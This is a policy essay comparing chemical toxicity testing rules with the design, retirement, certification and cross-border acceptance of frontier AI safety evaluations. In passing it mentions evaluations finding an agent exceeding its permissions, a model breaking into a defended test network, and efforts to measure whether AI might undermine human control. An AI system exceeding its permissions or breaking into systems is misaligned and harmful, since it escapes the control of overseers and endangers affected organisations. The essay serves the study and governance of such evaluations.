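The OECD can wait for someone to propose a change to a test because its tests usually go out of date slowly. An AI law could instead list events that require the regulator to review an evaluation within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The obvious candidates are saturation, leaked questions and a real incident that contradicts a result.

Laws need careful wording about saturated tests because a high score on a test of dangerous capability is also a warning. A law that automatically withdrew saturated tests would have removed the UK's Zero Energy network just as it produced its most serious finding. When a test saturates, the law should instead require the regulator to add a harder one and decide what the old one can still be used for, such as showing that weak models lack the capability.

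Testers can check for leaked questions by writing new ones of the same kind. Suppose a model scores 90% on 200 old questions and 78% on 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ 0.036,

or 3.6 percentage points, so the gap of 12 points is too large to put down to chance. The new questions might simply be harder. To rule that out, testers can give both sets to a model whose training ended before the old questions existed. If that model does equally well on both, leakage is the likeliest explanation.

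Whether an incident casts doubt on an evaluation depends on what the evaluation found. If a regulator cleared a model because tests found that the model could not break into a defended network, one confirmed break-in by that model is enough to reopen the question. If the evaluation found that an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 1,000, about 1,000 such cases in a million tasks would be consistent with the result. Only a clearly higher rate would contradict it, so developers would have to count incidents, not just report the dramatic ones.

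### Expiry dates and emergency withdrawal

An expiry date would remove a test if the regulator did nothing. Guideline 406 and the FDA's 1980 handbook lasted as long as they did because nobody had to act to keep them. An AI evaluation could expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons, including recent scores, the result of a leakage check and any relevant incidents. An overworked agency might then let a good test lapse by accident, so the law should state that the developer must still show that its model is safe after a test lapses.

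A year is too long to wait to withdraw a test whose answers have been posted online. Under the OECD's 2009 guide, coordinators can approve an urgently needed new guideline in writing, but deletions go through the usual procedure. Toxicologists rarely need to delete a test faster, because a lethal-dose test does not suddenly become misleading. An AI regulator should be able to suspend a test for perhaps 90 days, starting the day its answers leak, and then restore, repair or delete it.

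The suspension could cover only the results that the fault undermines. For example, a leak casts doubt on a model's refusals in a safeguard test but not on its low score in a capability test.

### Running the old and new tests together

For several years the OECD accepted both Guideline 401 and its replacements, and a company could use whichever suited it. AI developers should not have that choice, because they would be tempted to pick the test their model did best on. During a changeover they could run both the old and new tests, and the regulator could treat a model as potentially dangerous if either test flagged it. This would cause more false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models and their errors were independent, the two together would wrongly flag almost 10%.

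Running two tests costs much less with software than with animals. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra a dozen times on Zero Energy would cost roughly $2,000, based on the median cost of a successful run. Nearly all the expense of a test like this goes to building it.

The overlap also shows how scores on the two tests relate. If models that score 80% on the old test tend to score 55% on the new one, the regulator has a starting point for moving a threshold of 80%. This works only while the old test can still distinguish between models. Once the leading models all score 99% on it, comparing their scores on the two tests reveals almost nothing, and the regulator has to use older, weaker models instead. The regulator should therefore commission a replacement while the old test still seems to work well, so that the overlap can start before the old test saturates.

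### Models cleared under the old test

The OECD's rule for old studies is lenient because neither the substance nor the quality of the study has changed. The lethal dose measured in a 1990 pesticide study is still useful, and repeating the study would kill more animals needlessly. A model's weights don't change after a test either, but the test result may have been wrong. How a regulator treats earlier clearances should depend on why it retired the test.

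| Reason for retiring the test | What to do about models it cleared |
|---|---|
| Leading models all score near the top | Keep the clearance of models that scored well below the danger threshold |
| Leaked answers to a capability test | Keep the clearance, since a leak can only have raised the score |
| Leaked requests from a safeguard test | Retest with new requests |
| An incident showed that the test missed a danger | Retest, starting with the most widely used models |
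| A cheaper or more convenient test became available | Keep the clearance until the developer next changes the model |

Every clearance should also have its own expiry date, because better elicitation can reveal abilities that the original testers missed. A retest is most useful for a model that only its developer can run. If the weights are already public, a bad result is useful only as a warning to people who might be attacked.

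The OECD's cut-off rule would also need changing for AI evaluations. It depends on when a study began, which is fair to a laboratory halfway through an expensive animal experiment. But an AI developer could start an evaluation on the last permitted day, prolong it, and use the result to release a model months later. A safer rule would require developers to finish the old test and release the model before the cut-off.

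### Who can contest a withdrawal

Because the OECD's coordinators work by consensus, a few governments can hold up the deletion of a test. Industry, trade unions, environmental organisations and animal protection groups can send comments or experts, but they don't decide. The 2009 guide requires anyone proposing a deletion to show that it would not compromise regulators' existing or foreseeable needs and is acceptable under the rules on sharing data. These conditions are sensible for a test that is merely old, but meeting them would take too long when a test is giving false reassurance.

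Many parties would have a legitimate interest in whether an AI evaluation is withdrawn. A developer could lose a clearance it had paid for, and the institute that built the test could lose income or prestige. Other governments might rely on the results. Independent researchers have no model at stake, but they may be the first to find a fault, so they should be able to request a withdrawal and get a written answer.

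The regulator could make the first decision and let any of these parties appeal to a small panel of experts with no stake in the outcome. A test that seems to be clearing dangerous models should be withdrawn immediately, even if someone appeals, while a test alleged to be too strict should stay in force until the panel decides. This favours caution but burdens companies with harmless models, so the panel needs a deadline, perhaps 60 days. The panel also needs to see the test questions, including secret ones, or it will have to take the regulator's word for what they measure.

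### How many replacements must be in preparation

The timing can be worked out roughly with an illustration. Suppose a test stays informative for *L* months from the time its designers fix its difficulty, and that building, validating and adopting it takes *D* months. Regulators can then use it for *L* − *D* months. They need a new test every *L* − *D* months and each takes *D* months to prepare, so the average number of successors in preparation at any time is

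D / (L − D).

For a test that stays informative for 18 months, this gives:

| Time to build and adopt (*D*) | Time in use (*L* − *D*) | Successors in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 0.5 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 18 months | None | No number is enough |

A figure of 0.5 means that somebody is working on a successor test half the time. Doubling the preparation time from 6 to 12 months quadruples the work in progress, because each test takes twice as long to prepare and regulators need new tests twice as often. If preparation takes 18 months, every test is obsolete on the day it is adopted, no matter how many teams are working.

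The timeline in the first row would be hard to meet. If a new test took five months to build, as Zero Energy did, only one month would remain for validation and adoption. The OECD's procedure takes at least 18 months, and its 18-month transition alone would take up the test's whole life.

Slow adoption is manageable in chemistry because toxicity tests stay useful for much longer than AI evaluations. If a test stays useful for thirty years but adoption takes the first ten, it is in use for twenty years, and a successor has to be in preparation for half of that time.

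If each test must run alongside its successor for three months, regulators need a new test more often, every *L* − *D* − 3 months. The overlap raises the average number of tests in preparation from 0.5 to 0.67 if preparation takes 6 months, and from 2 to 4 if it takes 12.

Building tests in advance doesn't help much, because they become outdated as models improve, even if unused. Making each test much harder than current models can manage would keep it useful for longer, although Zero Energy shows that the gain may be brief. Preparing tests faster is more dependable. Regulators could do that by approving the method for writing tasks and then replacing only the tasks, much as Chinese companies update their own question banks.

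### The costs of frequent change

Each new test makes it harder to compare today's models with earlier ones. If the success rate on a hacking evaluation falls from 60% to 40% after a change of test, legislators cannot tell whether models have become less dangerous or the tasks have become harder. It helps to run both tests on the same models for a period and use the results to link the two scales, but every link adds error. Suppose each link has a standard error of 4 percentage points and the errors are independent. A regulator that changes its test every six months will make four links in two years, with a combined standard error of 4 × √4, or 8 points. Changing the test once a year would reduce this to 5.7 points.

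One remedy is to keep running a retired test on a few models each year to follow the trend, without counting the results towards a legal threshold. The test stops showing the trend once every new model gets full marks, so the regulator would need to keep several retired tests of different difficulty.

Frequent changes to tests also give companies more chances to get rid of a test that their models fail. A company whose model fails a test will look for faults in it and will often find real ones, such as the wrong file name in the joint exercise on AI agents.

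Regulators can borrow the OECD's distinction between correcting a guideline and deleting it. If a question is faulty, the regulator can repair it and rescore every model, including those of companies that did not complain. If the whole test is faulty, withdrawing it should not clear a model that failed it. That model should have to take the replacement test, and the regulator should publish the new threshold before anyone knows how the model will score. The company would then gain little by attacking a sound test, but it could still get a faulty one removed.

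## Certifying evaluators and accepting results across borders

A law that requires testing needs a check on both the test method and the laboratory that runs it, because the results are worthless if the method doesn't work or the laboratory is dishonest. ICCVAM abandoned its breast cancer cell test in 2011 because laboratories following the method could not reproduce each other's results. In the 1970s, American regulators found that a large laboratory had invented some of the results of standard animal studies. Chemical regulators use Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) to check laboratories.

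### The fraud behind Good Laboratory Practice

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs, pesticides and household chemicals for their manufacturers. By common estimates it did more than a third of American toxicity testing. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, examined an IBT study of the painkiller naproxen and found results that could not be right. Investigators later learned that staff had reported analyses nobody had performed and had replaced dead rats without recording it. Regulators audited hundreds of IBT's studies and rejected about seven in ten. A jury convicted three former managers of fraud in 1983.

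The tests IBT claimed to run were ordinary and had little wrong with their design. The fraud lasted because regulators mostly read final reports, which looked normal, and seldom asked for the laboratory's original records. Many of the products stayed on sale while their manufacturers repeated the studies.

The FDA had also found serious faults in studies by the drug company G.D. Searle. The agency proposed rules for laboratories in 1976 and finalized them in December 1978. The OECD adopted its own version in 1981 and revised it in 1997.

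### What inspectors check

A government inspector visits a GLP laboratory every two or three years, as a rule, and traces some finished studies from the final report back to the original records. The inspector wants to see:

- one named person responsible for each study
- a written plan that this person approved before the study began, with a signed reason for every later change
- quality assurance staff who took no part in the study and report to the laboratory's management
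- calibrated instruments, written procedures, and proof of what the test substance was
- original data that staff signed and dated at the time, in an archive complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct the study

Falsifying a study under these rules requires more people to cooperate and leaves more traces. If one set of records shows that a rat died and another shows it gaining weight a month later, anyone who compares them will find the discrepancy.

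An AI version would be easy to write. An evaluator could register a plan before testing, record the exact model and safeguards, and log every attempt, including those it discarded. SecureBio tested a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused, and such a record would have shown which variant it was.

The usual criticism of GLP is that it certifies record-keeping and not scientific quality. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues made this case in 2009 about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that imitates oestrogen. The FDA had based its view of its safety largely on two big industry-funded GLP studies, and had given less weight to many academic studies that reported harm at low doses. Myers and colleagues pointed out that one of the two GLP studies had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, so it was unlikely to detect an effect however well it was documented.

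Defenders of GLP replied that academic studies are often small and that regulators can rarely inspect their raw data. GLP lets a regulator trust that a study happened as described, an assurance IBT's clients lacked, but someone still has to judge whether the study was worth doing. Even if all the institutes that tested Llama 3.1 in 2024 had kept perfect logs and passed a GLP inspection, the scores they obtained on the reading test would still have differed by nine points.

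### How Mutual Acceptance of Data works

In May 1981 the OECD's Council decided that member countries must accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the data meet two conditions. The laboratory must have used an OECD Test Guideline, and it must have followed GLP. Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a new chemical in Japan, Germany and the United States:

1. The OECD countries have already agreed on a Test Guideline for the hazard in question.
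2. The Japanese government inspects the laboratory and confirms that it follows GLP.
3. Inspectors from other countries periodically visit Japan to check that its inspections are good enough, which is why German officials need not visit the laboratory themselves.
4. The laboratory runs the study once.
5. The company sends the same study to all three governments, and none of them may demand a repeat merely because the work was done abroad.
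6. Each government decides for itself whether to allow, restrict or label the chemical.

The third step, inspection, came later than the rest. In 1981 countries agreed to trust each other's laboratories without agreeing on how to inspect them. A further Council decision in 1989 required each country to set up an inspection programme, and a 1997 decision opened the system to countries outside the OECD. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa have joined, but China stayed out for at least the system's first four decades.

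Without a shared agreement, the OECD's 24 members in 1981 would have needed 276 separate treaties to cover every pair of countries. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its chemical safety work saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year, mostly because laboratories don't repeat tests. The OECD was assessing its own programme, and the figure depends on assumptions about how many tests countries would otherwise have demanded. But even a much smaller saving would exceed the cost of inspectors and meetings.

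Countries share the data but make their own decisions. For example, the EU ended its approval of the fungicide chlorothalonil in 2019, while American farmers went on using it. A regulator may also find fault with a foreign study, ask the other country's inspectors to audit it, or require a test that the study did not cover. The commitment is probably acceptable to so many governments because it doesn't require them to adopt anyone else's view of how much risk is tolerable.

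Mutual acceptance does remove some of the protection that duplicate testing provided by accident. Suppose a test misses one dangerous product in five. If ten countries rely on a single study, a dangerous product has a 20% chance of getting past all ten. If two countries each run the test and share their results, the chance falls to 4%, provided their errors are independent. Since AI evaluations are cheap to repeat, an AI agreement could require two institutes, instead of one, to test each important model.

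### Designation in California and Connecticut

American states have started with rules for certifying the people who do the testing. California's SB 813, signed by the governor on September 9, 2026, lets the state recognise AI auditors with expertise in assessing risk as independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for recognising them. The criteria must cover an applicant's staff, skill in assessing risk, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses.

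An applicant must list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, but the act doesn't expressly require evidence that they are valid, though the agency could ask for it in its criteria. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says one aim of the bill is to ensure that these organisations "use credible methodologies". The grounds for suspending an organisation include misrepresentation, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. They don't include continuing to use an obsolete test, unless the agency treats that as a failure to follow "appropriate standards".

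No company has to hire an IVO. The successive versions on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early draft gave companies a strong reason to do so. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final act, an audit that follows a standard the agency has identified is relevant evidence in such a case, but not conclusive. The draft would have brought IVOs more customers, but it would also have rewarded developers for choosing the most lenient IVO.

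In late August, the legislature also dropped a plan for the state to write minimum safety standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed that change but still called a state framework for IVOs premature. Its objection has some force, because California will be judging whether evaluators are competent before anyone has settled what they should measure.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires the state's consumer protection department to run a smaller pilot programme from October 2027 to March 2031. The department may approve up to five organisations, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), and a policy institute must evaluate the results.

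Each applicant in Connecticut proposes the harms it will look for, the level of risk it considers acceptable, the metrics and the target scores. Two approved organisations could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. The state could learn from comparing five approaches, provided that several of them assess the same models. But letting applicants propose the acceptable level of risk gives them a power that chemical laboratories have never had. A laboratory working under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) reports its results, such as how many rats died, and the government decides what they mean.

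### Making valid methods a condition

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a way of considering methods when designating evaluators. The proposal starts from the distinction chemical regulators make between showing that an evaluator can apply a method properly and showing that the method supports the evaluator's conclusions.

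Under the proposal, the requirement to use validated methods would be introduced in stages, because few such methods exist. At first, the body that designates evaluators would check their technical skill, their knowledge of the field in which people use the AI, and their quality management. As research bodies and measurement institutes validated methods, evaluators would have to use them to keep their designation. Until then, evaluators would have to disclose when no validated or sufficiently reliable method can answer a question they have been asked.

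The staging avoids the mistake in the American hormone-screening law, which delayed all testing until the tests were ready. But nobody has an obvious duty to finish the first stage. Validation costs money and may show that an evaluator's main product doesn't work, so established evaluators could be content to wait. A publicly funded plan that sets dates for validating particular methods would make the promise of validation more believable.

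Several of their other proposals resemble GLP. Evaluators would record their plans before testing and justify later changes. The oversight body would re-examine a sample of finished evaluations, some picked at random and others because the stakes were high or somebody had complained. Evaluators would also take proficiency tests, sometimes hidden among their routine work so they could not prepare. An organisation would qualify only for particular kinds of work, so being qualified to assess AI tutors would not allow it to certify a model's hacking ability.

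A hidden proficiency test could work well for AI evaluators. The oversight body could send an evaluator a model trained to conceal a harmless skill and see whether the evaluator finds it. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) has no equivalent, since its inspectors examine a study's records without knowing the right answer.

Kalkar and colleagues leave open how to tell when an evaluator's methods have become outdated. Among the eight American laws and bills they survey, they note a rule on outdated methods only in an Ohio bill, which legislators had not passed by October 2026. Under that bill, an organisation could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. If designations expired every year unless evaluators showed that their tests still worked on current models, the burden of proof would fall on the evaluators, who know most about the tests.

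In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for any of this. She argues that people are discussing auditing and verification before the science can support them. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. This objection is strongest for tests of a model's propensities. It is weaker for tests of capabilities, because an organisation that tests whether a model can break into a network can already show its client, and an inspector, what the model did.

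### Who pays

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) has always allowed chemical companies to pay the laboratories that test their products. This is tolerable because the Test Guideline fixes most of what a laboratory does. AI evaluators choose their own methods, so a desire to please the client can affect which tasks they choose, what time limit they set and how much effort they put into elicitation, even if they falsify no data.

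SB 813 lets an IVO charge the company it assesses market rates, but forbids payment that depends on the result. An IVO that hopes to be hired again still has an incentive to please the company. Kalkar and colleagues compare this incentive with the one credit rating agencies faced before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for their own ratings and could take their business elsewhere if they did not like the ratings they got.

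The numbers for AI could be just as bad. If each of four evaluators has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, a developer that hires all four has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting at least one favourable report. It can then publish only a favourable report and withhold the rest.

Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would select the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of work. In the United States, compulsory fees already fund the body that oversees company auditors. Kalkar and colleagues work in the evaluation field, which would gain from guaranteed funding, but the case for separating payment from selection doesn't depend on their motives. The drawback is that a small group of administrators would control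 nearly all the work, and evaluators would learn to please them instead of developers.

EU food law has a simpler protection. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the European Food Safety Authority of the studies they commission for an application before the studies start. An AI regulator could keep a similar register of the evaluations developers commission. A developer could still choose its evaluator, but everybody would know how many evaluators it had tried.

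### Access and publication

Separate arrangements developed inside the companies in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's conditions for independence include holding no equity in the company being evaluated. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

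OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and on November 5 it published the first big report from this period. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Refusing money protected METR from one kind of pressure but did not give it control over what readers could see.

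A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company in a December 4 letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and declined to give the committee the full report. White said the missing information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote.

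The company's reason is plausible, and chemical companies keep trade secrets too. But a pesticide manufacturer can't hide a formula from the EPA, only from its competitors, and a GLP inspector can open the laboratory's archive. METR's readers, by contrast, have to trust both METR's judgement and Anthropic's judgement about which parts of the evidence readers may see.

Kalkar and colleagues would replace that with different levels of disclosure. The company and the oversight body would receive the complete report, and regulators and courts could obtain it when a company had to correct something. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits. A separate authority would settle disputes over access. An evaluator denied essential information could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding information. Legislators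 would see only combined, anonymous findings, so even this plan would not have given the MPs what they wanted.

SB 813 does not give a designated organisation the power to demand access. The European Commission can already demand access for its own evaluations, and extending that power to outside evaluators would improve their work more than certifying them would.

### What the institutes have agreed

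A result from one of these evaluators has no official standing in another country. The closest thing to an international forum on the subject is the network of government AI institutes that ran the joint testing exercises. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

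In February 2026 the members agreed on principles for the objectives, transparency and reproducibility of evaluations, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). They left open how much information evaluators should share and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. They met in Seoul later that year, as they completed their first best-practice guidance.

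Individual institutes have since published answers to the open questions. UK AISI summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods as fully as possible but withhold dangerous data and techniques for bypassing safeguards. The network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

The members have agreed on how to evaluate well, but not on any particular test or on a duty to accept one another's results.

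| What mutual acceptance needs | Chemicals | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed method | OECD Test Guidelines | General guidance on good practice |
| Inspected laboratories | National GLP inspectors | California's criteria due by 2028; Connecticut's pilot from October 2027 |
| A check on the inspectors | Visits by inspectors from other countries | None |
| A duty to accept the data | The OECD's 1981 decision | None |
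| Control over the final decision | Each country | Each country |

Agreements to accept evaluation results across borders matter most for models that only their developers can run, since any institute can download and test an open-weight model. A Google Public Policy Fellow reports in an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that Britain's institute was the only non-American body with early access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos. Governments other than the British and American ones had to rely on findings from Britain, the United States or the company itself.

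### Secret questions and classified tests

A Test Guideline works across borders because anyone can read it. A laboratory in India can follow the same steps as one in Norway, and a regulator in Canada can check whether either left something out. Some AI evaluations, by contrast, depend on questions that only the test's owner has seen.

Sharing the questions with every participating institute would make a leak more likely. If each of ten institutes had a 3% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). It is safer to publish the procedure for writing and scoring the questions, keep the questions themselves in one or two places, and let foreign inspectors examine them there.

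Cryptographically secure environments may also help. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses them to build trust in private benchmarks. In principle, such an environment can run one party's secret questions on another party's secret model without revealing either. It could prove that a certain test produced a certain score, but inspectors would still have to read the questions to judge whether they were any good.

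In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) prefers public benchmarks that anyone can interpret. Taylor runs an AI company and previously set up the US government's centre for AI standards. Public tests would make it much easier for countries to accept each other's results, since every country could check the method and rerun the tests. But the tests would also end up in training data. It would be reasonable to publish tests of ordinary reliability, for which new questions are easy to write, and keep tests of dangerous capabilities confidential.

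Results from classified tests, such as the US government's cyber benchmarks, are harder to accept across borders. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested documents about the American framework and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) describes the disclosure as very partial in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. If the US government announced that a model had passed, Kenya or France would have no data to examine and could only accept or reject the conclusion. Chemical regulators, by contrast, accept the data and draw their own conclusions.

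Governments have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's network would help an attacker, and a test based on intelligence about real weapons could reveal what the intelligence services know. Close allies can share some of this information. The Cambridge researcher Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government is "very robust" and rests on existing intelligence ties. An arrangement built on those ties would exclude most of the world, including several members of the institutes' network.

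CEPA's essay concludes that London is the best place for an independent appraisal when the next crisis comes. The British institute has a strong technical record, but it cannot impose its decisions, and Bradley doubts that any single evaluator could set global standards. Relying on one institute would also bring back the problem that if it misses a danger, every country that accepts its results misses it too.

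### Consensus and speed

The OECD's consensus rule makes the duty to accept data easier to defend, because no government has to accept a method it opposed. But the OECD's timetable would be too slow for AI. During a grace period like the OECD's 18 months, countries would have to accept results from a test they knew had stopped working.

Countries could agree by consensus on the testing rules that change slowly, such as what a test must measure, which records an evaluator must keep, and how to build and check tasks. They could delegate the rest to a technical committee, which could replace the tasks by majority vote. Any member country should be able to stop accepting clearances based on a test as soon as that country publishes evidence of a fault in it, without waiting for the others.

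The agreement could also let countries accept evidence of danger from almost any careful evaluator, and require an agreed method and an inspected laboratory only for results that clear a model. If an institute in Singapore records a model breaking into a hardened network, experts elsewhere can confirm this from the log, even if they know little about the institute. A clearance depends on how much effort the testers made, which is harder to judge from a log.

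Capability tests would be the easiest place for countries to start accepting each other's results, because a model that can attack a company's network in Seoul can probably attack a similar one in Nairobi. Countries would have good reason to repeat tests that depend on local law or language, such as whether an agent handles a patient's records properly. The network's joint exercise found that AI graders' agreement with people varied considerably by language.

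### The British proposal

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

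Mutual acceptance of test results is not one of those four subjects, but it would fit naturally in an agreement on independent checks. The G20 includes China, India and Brazil, none of which belongs to the institutes' network, so a G20 agreement could cover major developers and users of AI that the network does not. But it would need the consent of governments that distrust one another's laboratories far more than the OECD's members did in 1981. For these governments, promising to disclose incidents is a smaller commitment than promising to accept foreign test results, and disclosure would give every country some evidence for judging whether other countries' tests work.

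## Regulating when no valid test exists

Even if countries agree to accept one another's test results, sometimes there will be no valid result to accept. Suppose the answers to a required hacking test leak in March and the regulator suspends the test. Its replacement will be ready in June, but a developer wants to release a new model in April. If the regulator does nothing, whether the developer can release the model will depend on how the law is already written.

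The US Toxic Substances Control Act has had both defaults. From 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA and could go ahead after 90 days unless the agency acted. To require tests, the agency generally had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous, which is hard to do without tests. Congress reversed the default in 2016. The EPA must now reach a finding on each new chemical before production starts, and must restrict the chemical if the agency has too little information to judge it. The EU's REACH regulation is blunter, with an article titled "No data, no market" that bars companies from selling a chemical without registering the required data.

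An AI regulator has more than two choices, and each has a different cost when it turns out to be wrong.

| Rule for the gap | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the old test | Little | The harm, plus an official certificate of safety |
| Allow the release | None | The harm |
| Assume the danger is real and require safeguards | The safeguards, and some refusals of legitimate requests | Whatever gets past the safeguards |
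| Ask the developer for a safety argument | Some delay | The harm, if reviewers miss a weak step |
| Release in stages and monitor | A slower release | Harm in the early stages, and harm too rare to show up in them |
| Refuse approval until the new test is ready | Months without the model | Harm from the company's own use of it |

Invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose that delaying a harmless model costs 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one costs 100. Safeguards cost 0.2 units and prevent 90% of the harm. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected costs are:

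- 100*p* for releasing it without safeguards
- 0.2 + 10*p* for releasing it with safeguards
- 1 − *p* for refusing approval

Release without safeguards has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 0.2%, and refusal has the lowest when *p* is above about 7%. Between those values, the regulator should require safeguards. The missing test was supposed to help estimate *p*, but a rough estimate is enough here. A regulator who knows only that *p* is between 1% and 5% can still decide to require safeguards.

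### Safety margins

Chemical regulators almost never have a decisive test of how lifetime exposure to a substance affects people. They start from the highest dose at which an animal study found no harm and divide it by a factor for each thing they don't know. In 1954, two FDA scientists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed dividing by 100. Regulators now usually explain the figure as 10 for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people. The EPA can add more factors, typically of up to 10 each, if a study was short or an important study is missing.

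Suppose rats that ate a pesticide for 90 days showed no harm at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and nobody has done a longer study. The acceptable daily dose for people is then

5 / (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.005 milligrams per kilogram,

or 0.3 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. If the company pays for a two-year study and finds no harm at 3 milligrams, the regulator can drop the factor for the short study. The limit becomes 3 / (10 × 10) = 0.03 milligrams, six times higher, even though the new study found harmless only a lower dose than the old one had. The margin lets the regulator decide now and gives the company a reason to supply the missing evidence.

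Margins can be too strict when regulators multiply several worst cases together. Suppose each of the three ratios is typically about 3 and exceeds 10 only one time in twenty. If they vary independently and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their product exceeds about 220 only one time in twenty. Dividing by 1,000, the product of the three worst cases, is more than four times as strict as necessary for that level of confidence.

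Hormone screening under the US Food Quality Protection Act waited a decade for validated tests. But the Act also requires the EPA to divide exposure limits by a further 10 to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. Missing data therefore lowered the limit instead of postponing the decision. The EPA has often concluded that its data were good enough to reduce or drop the extra margin, so much of the argument has been about which data are reliable.

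An AI law could use a margin too. If the danger begins with attacks that would take a human expert 20 hours, a fourfold margin would require safeguards once a model can complete five-hour attacks. At the rate of progress that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, new models would go from five-hour to 20-hour attacks in about nine months.

But toxicologists have decades of comparisons between species to support their factors of 10, and nobody has similar data on how much a model's score can rise with better elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes one large increase. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a common type. With better tools, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

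The odds of success at the first attempt rose 47-fold, from 19 to 1 against to about 2.4 to 1 in favour. The same increase would raise a score of 1% to 32%. If regulators set a margin large enough to cover this case, they could clear hardly any model that had succeeded even once. This is an extreme example from 2024, when models depended more on outside tools, and regulators would need many such comparisons before they could choose a sensible margin.

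### Similar substances and weak evidence

Toxicologists can also infer a substance's hazards from data on similar ones, which they call read-across. This reduces animal testing and saves money, but a small difference in structure can matter a lot. Hexane, a solvent, damages nerves because the body turns it into a particular toxic product. Pentane has one carbon atom fewer and heptane has one more, and neither appears to damage nerves in the same way. An estimate of hexane's effect on nerves based on pentane and heptane would therefore have missed the damage. For this reason, a company that uses read-across under REACH has to explain why the similarity matters for the hazard it is assessing.

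Developers could argue in the same way that a new model is safe because it resembles an old one, and the European code already allows this argument through its exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer". The inference is reasonable for a minor update, but it would have been badly wrong for GPT-6 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, although GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so.

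When no single study settles the matter, toxicologists weigh several inconclusive ones together. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a substance is harmful, or odds of 1 to 4. Three studies each produce a result that is three times as likely for a harmful substance as for a harmless one. If the studies are independent, the odds become

1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75,

which is a probability of 87%. If all three share a flaw, so that together they tell the regulator no more than one of them would, the odds are only 0.75 and the probability is 43%.

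Without a defined approach, which combines tests by a fixed rule, experts have to judge how much each study counts, and they can disagree. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to be. The cancer agency had considered only publicly available studies, while the food authority also used unpublished ones from manufacturers. They also gave different weight to some of the studies that both considered.

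In the April example, the regulator might have the model's score on an older test, the results of a week of attempts by hired hackers, and the previous model's record. If the same company produced all three using the same tools and time limits, they would be worth much less than three independent studies. An official who wants more certainty should therefore look for a different kind of evidence before asking for more of the same.

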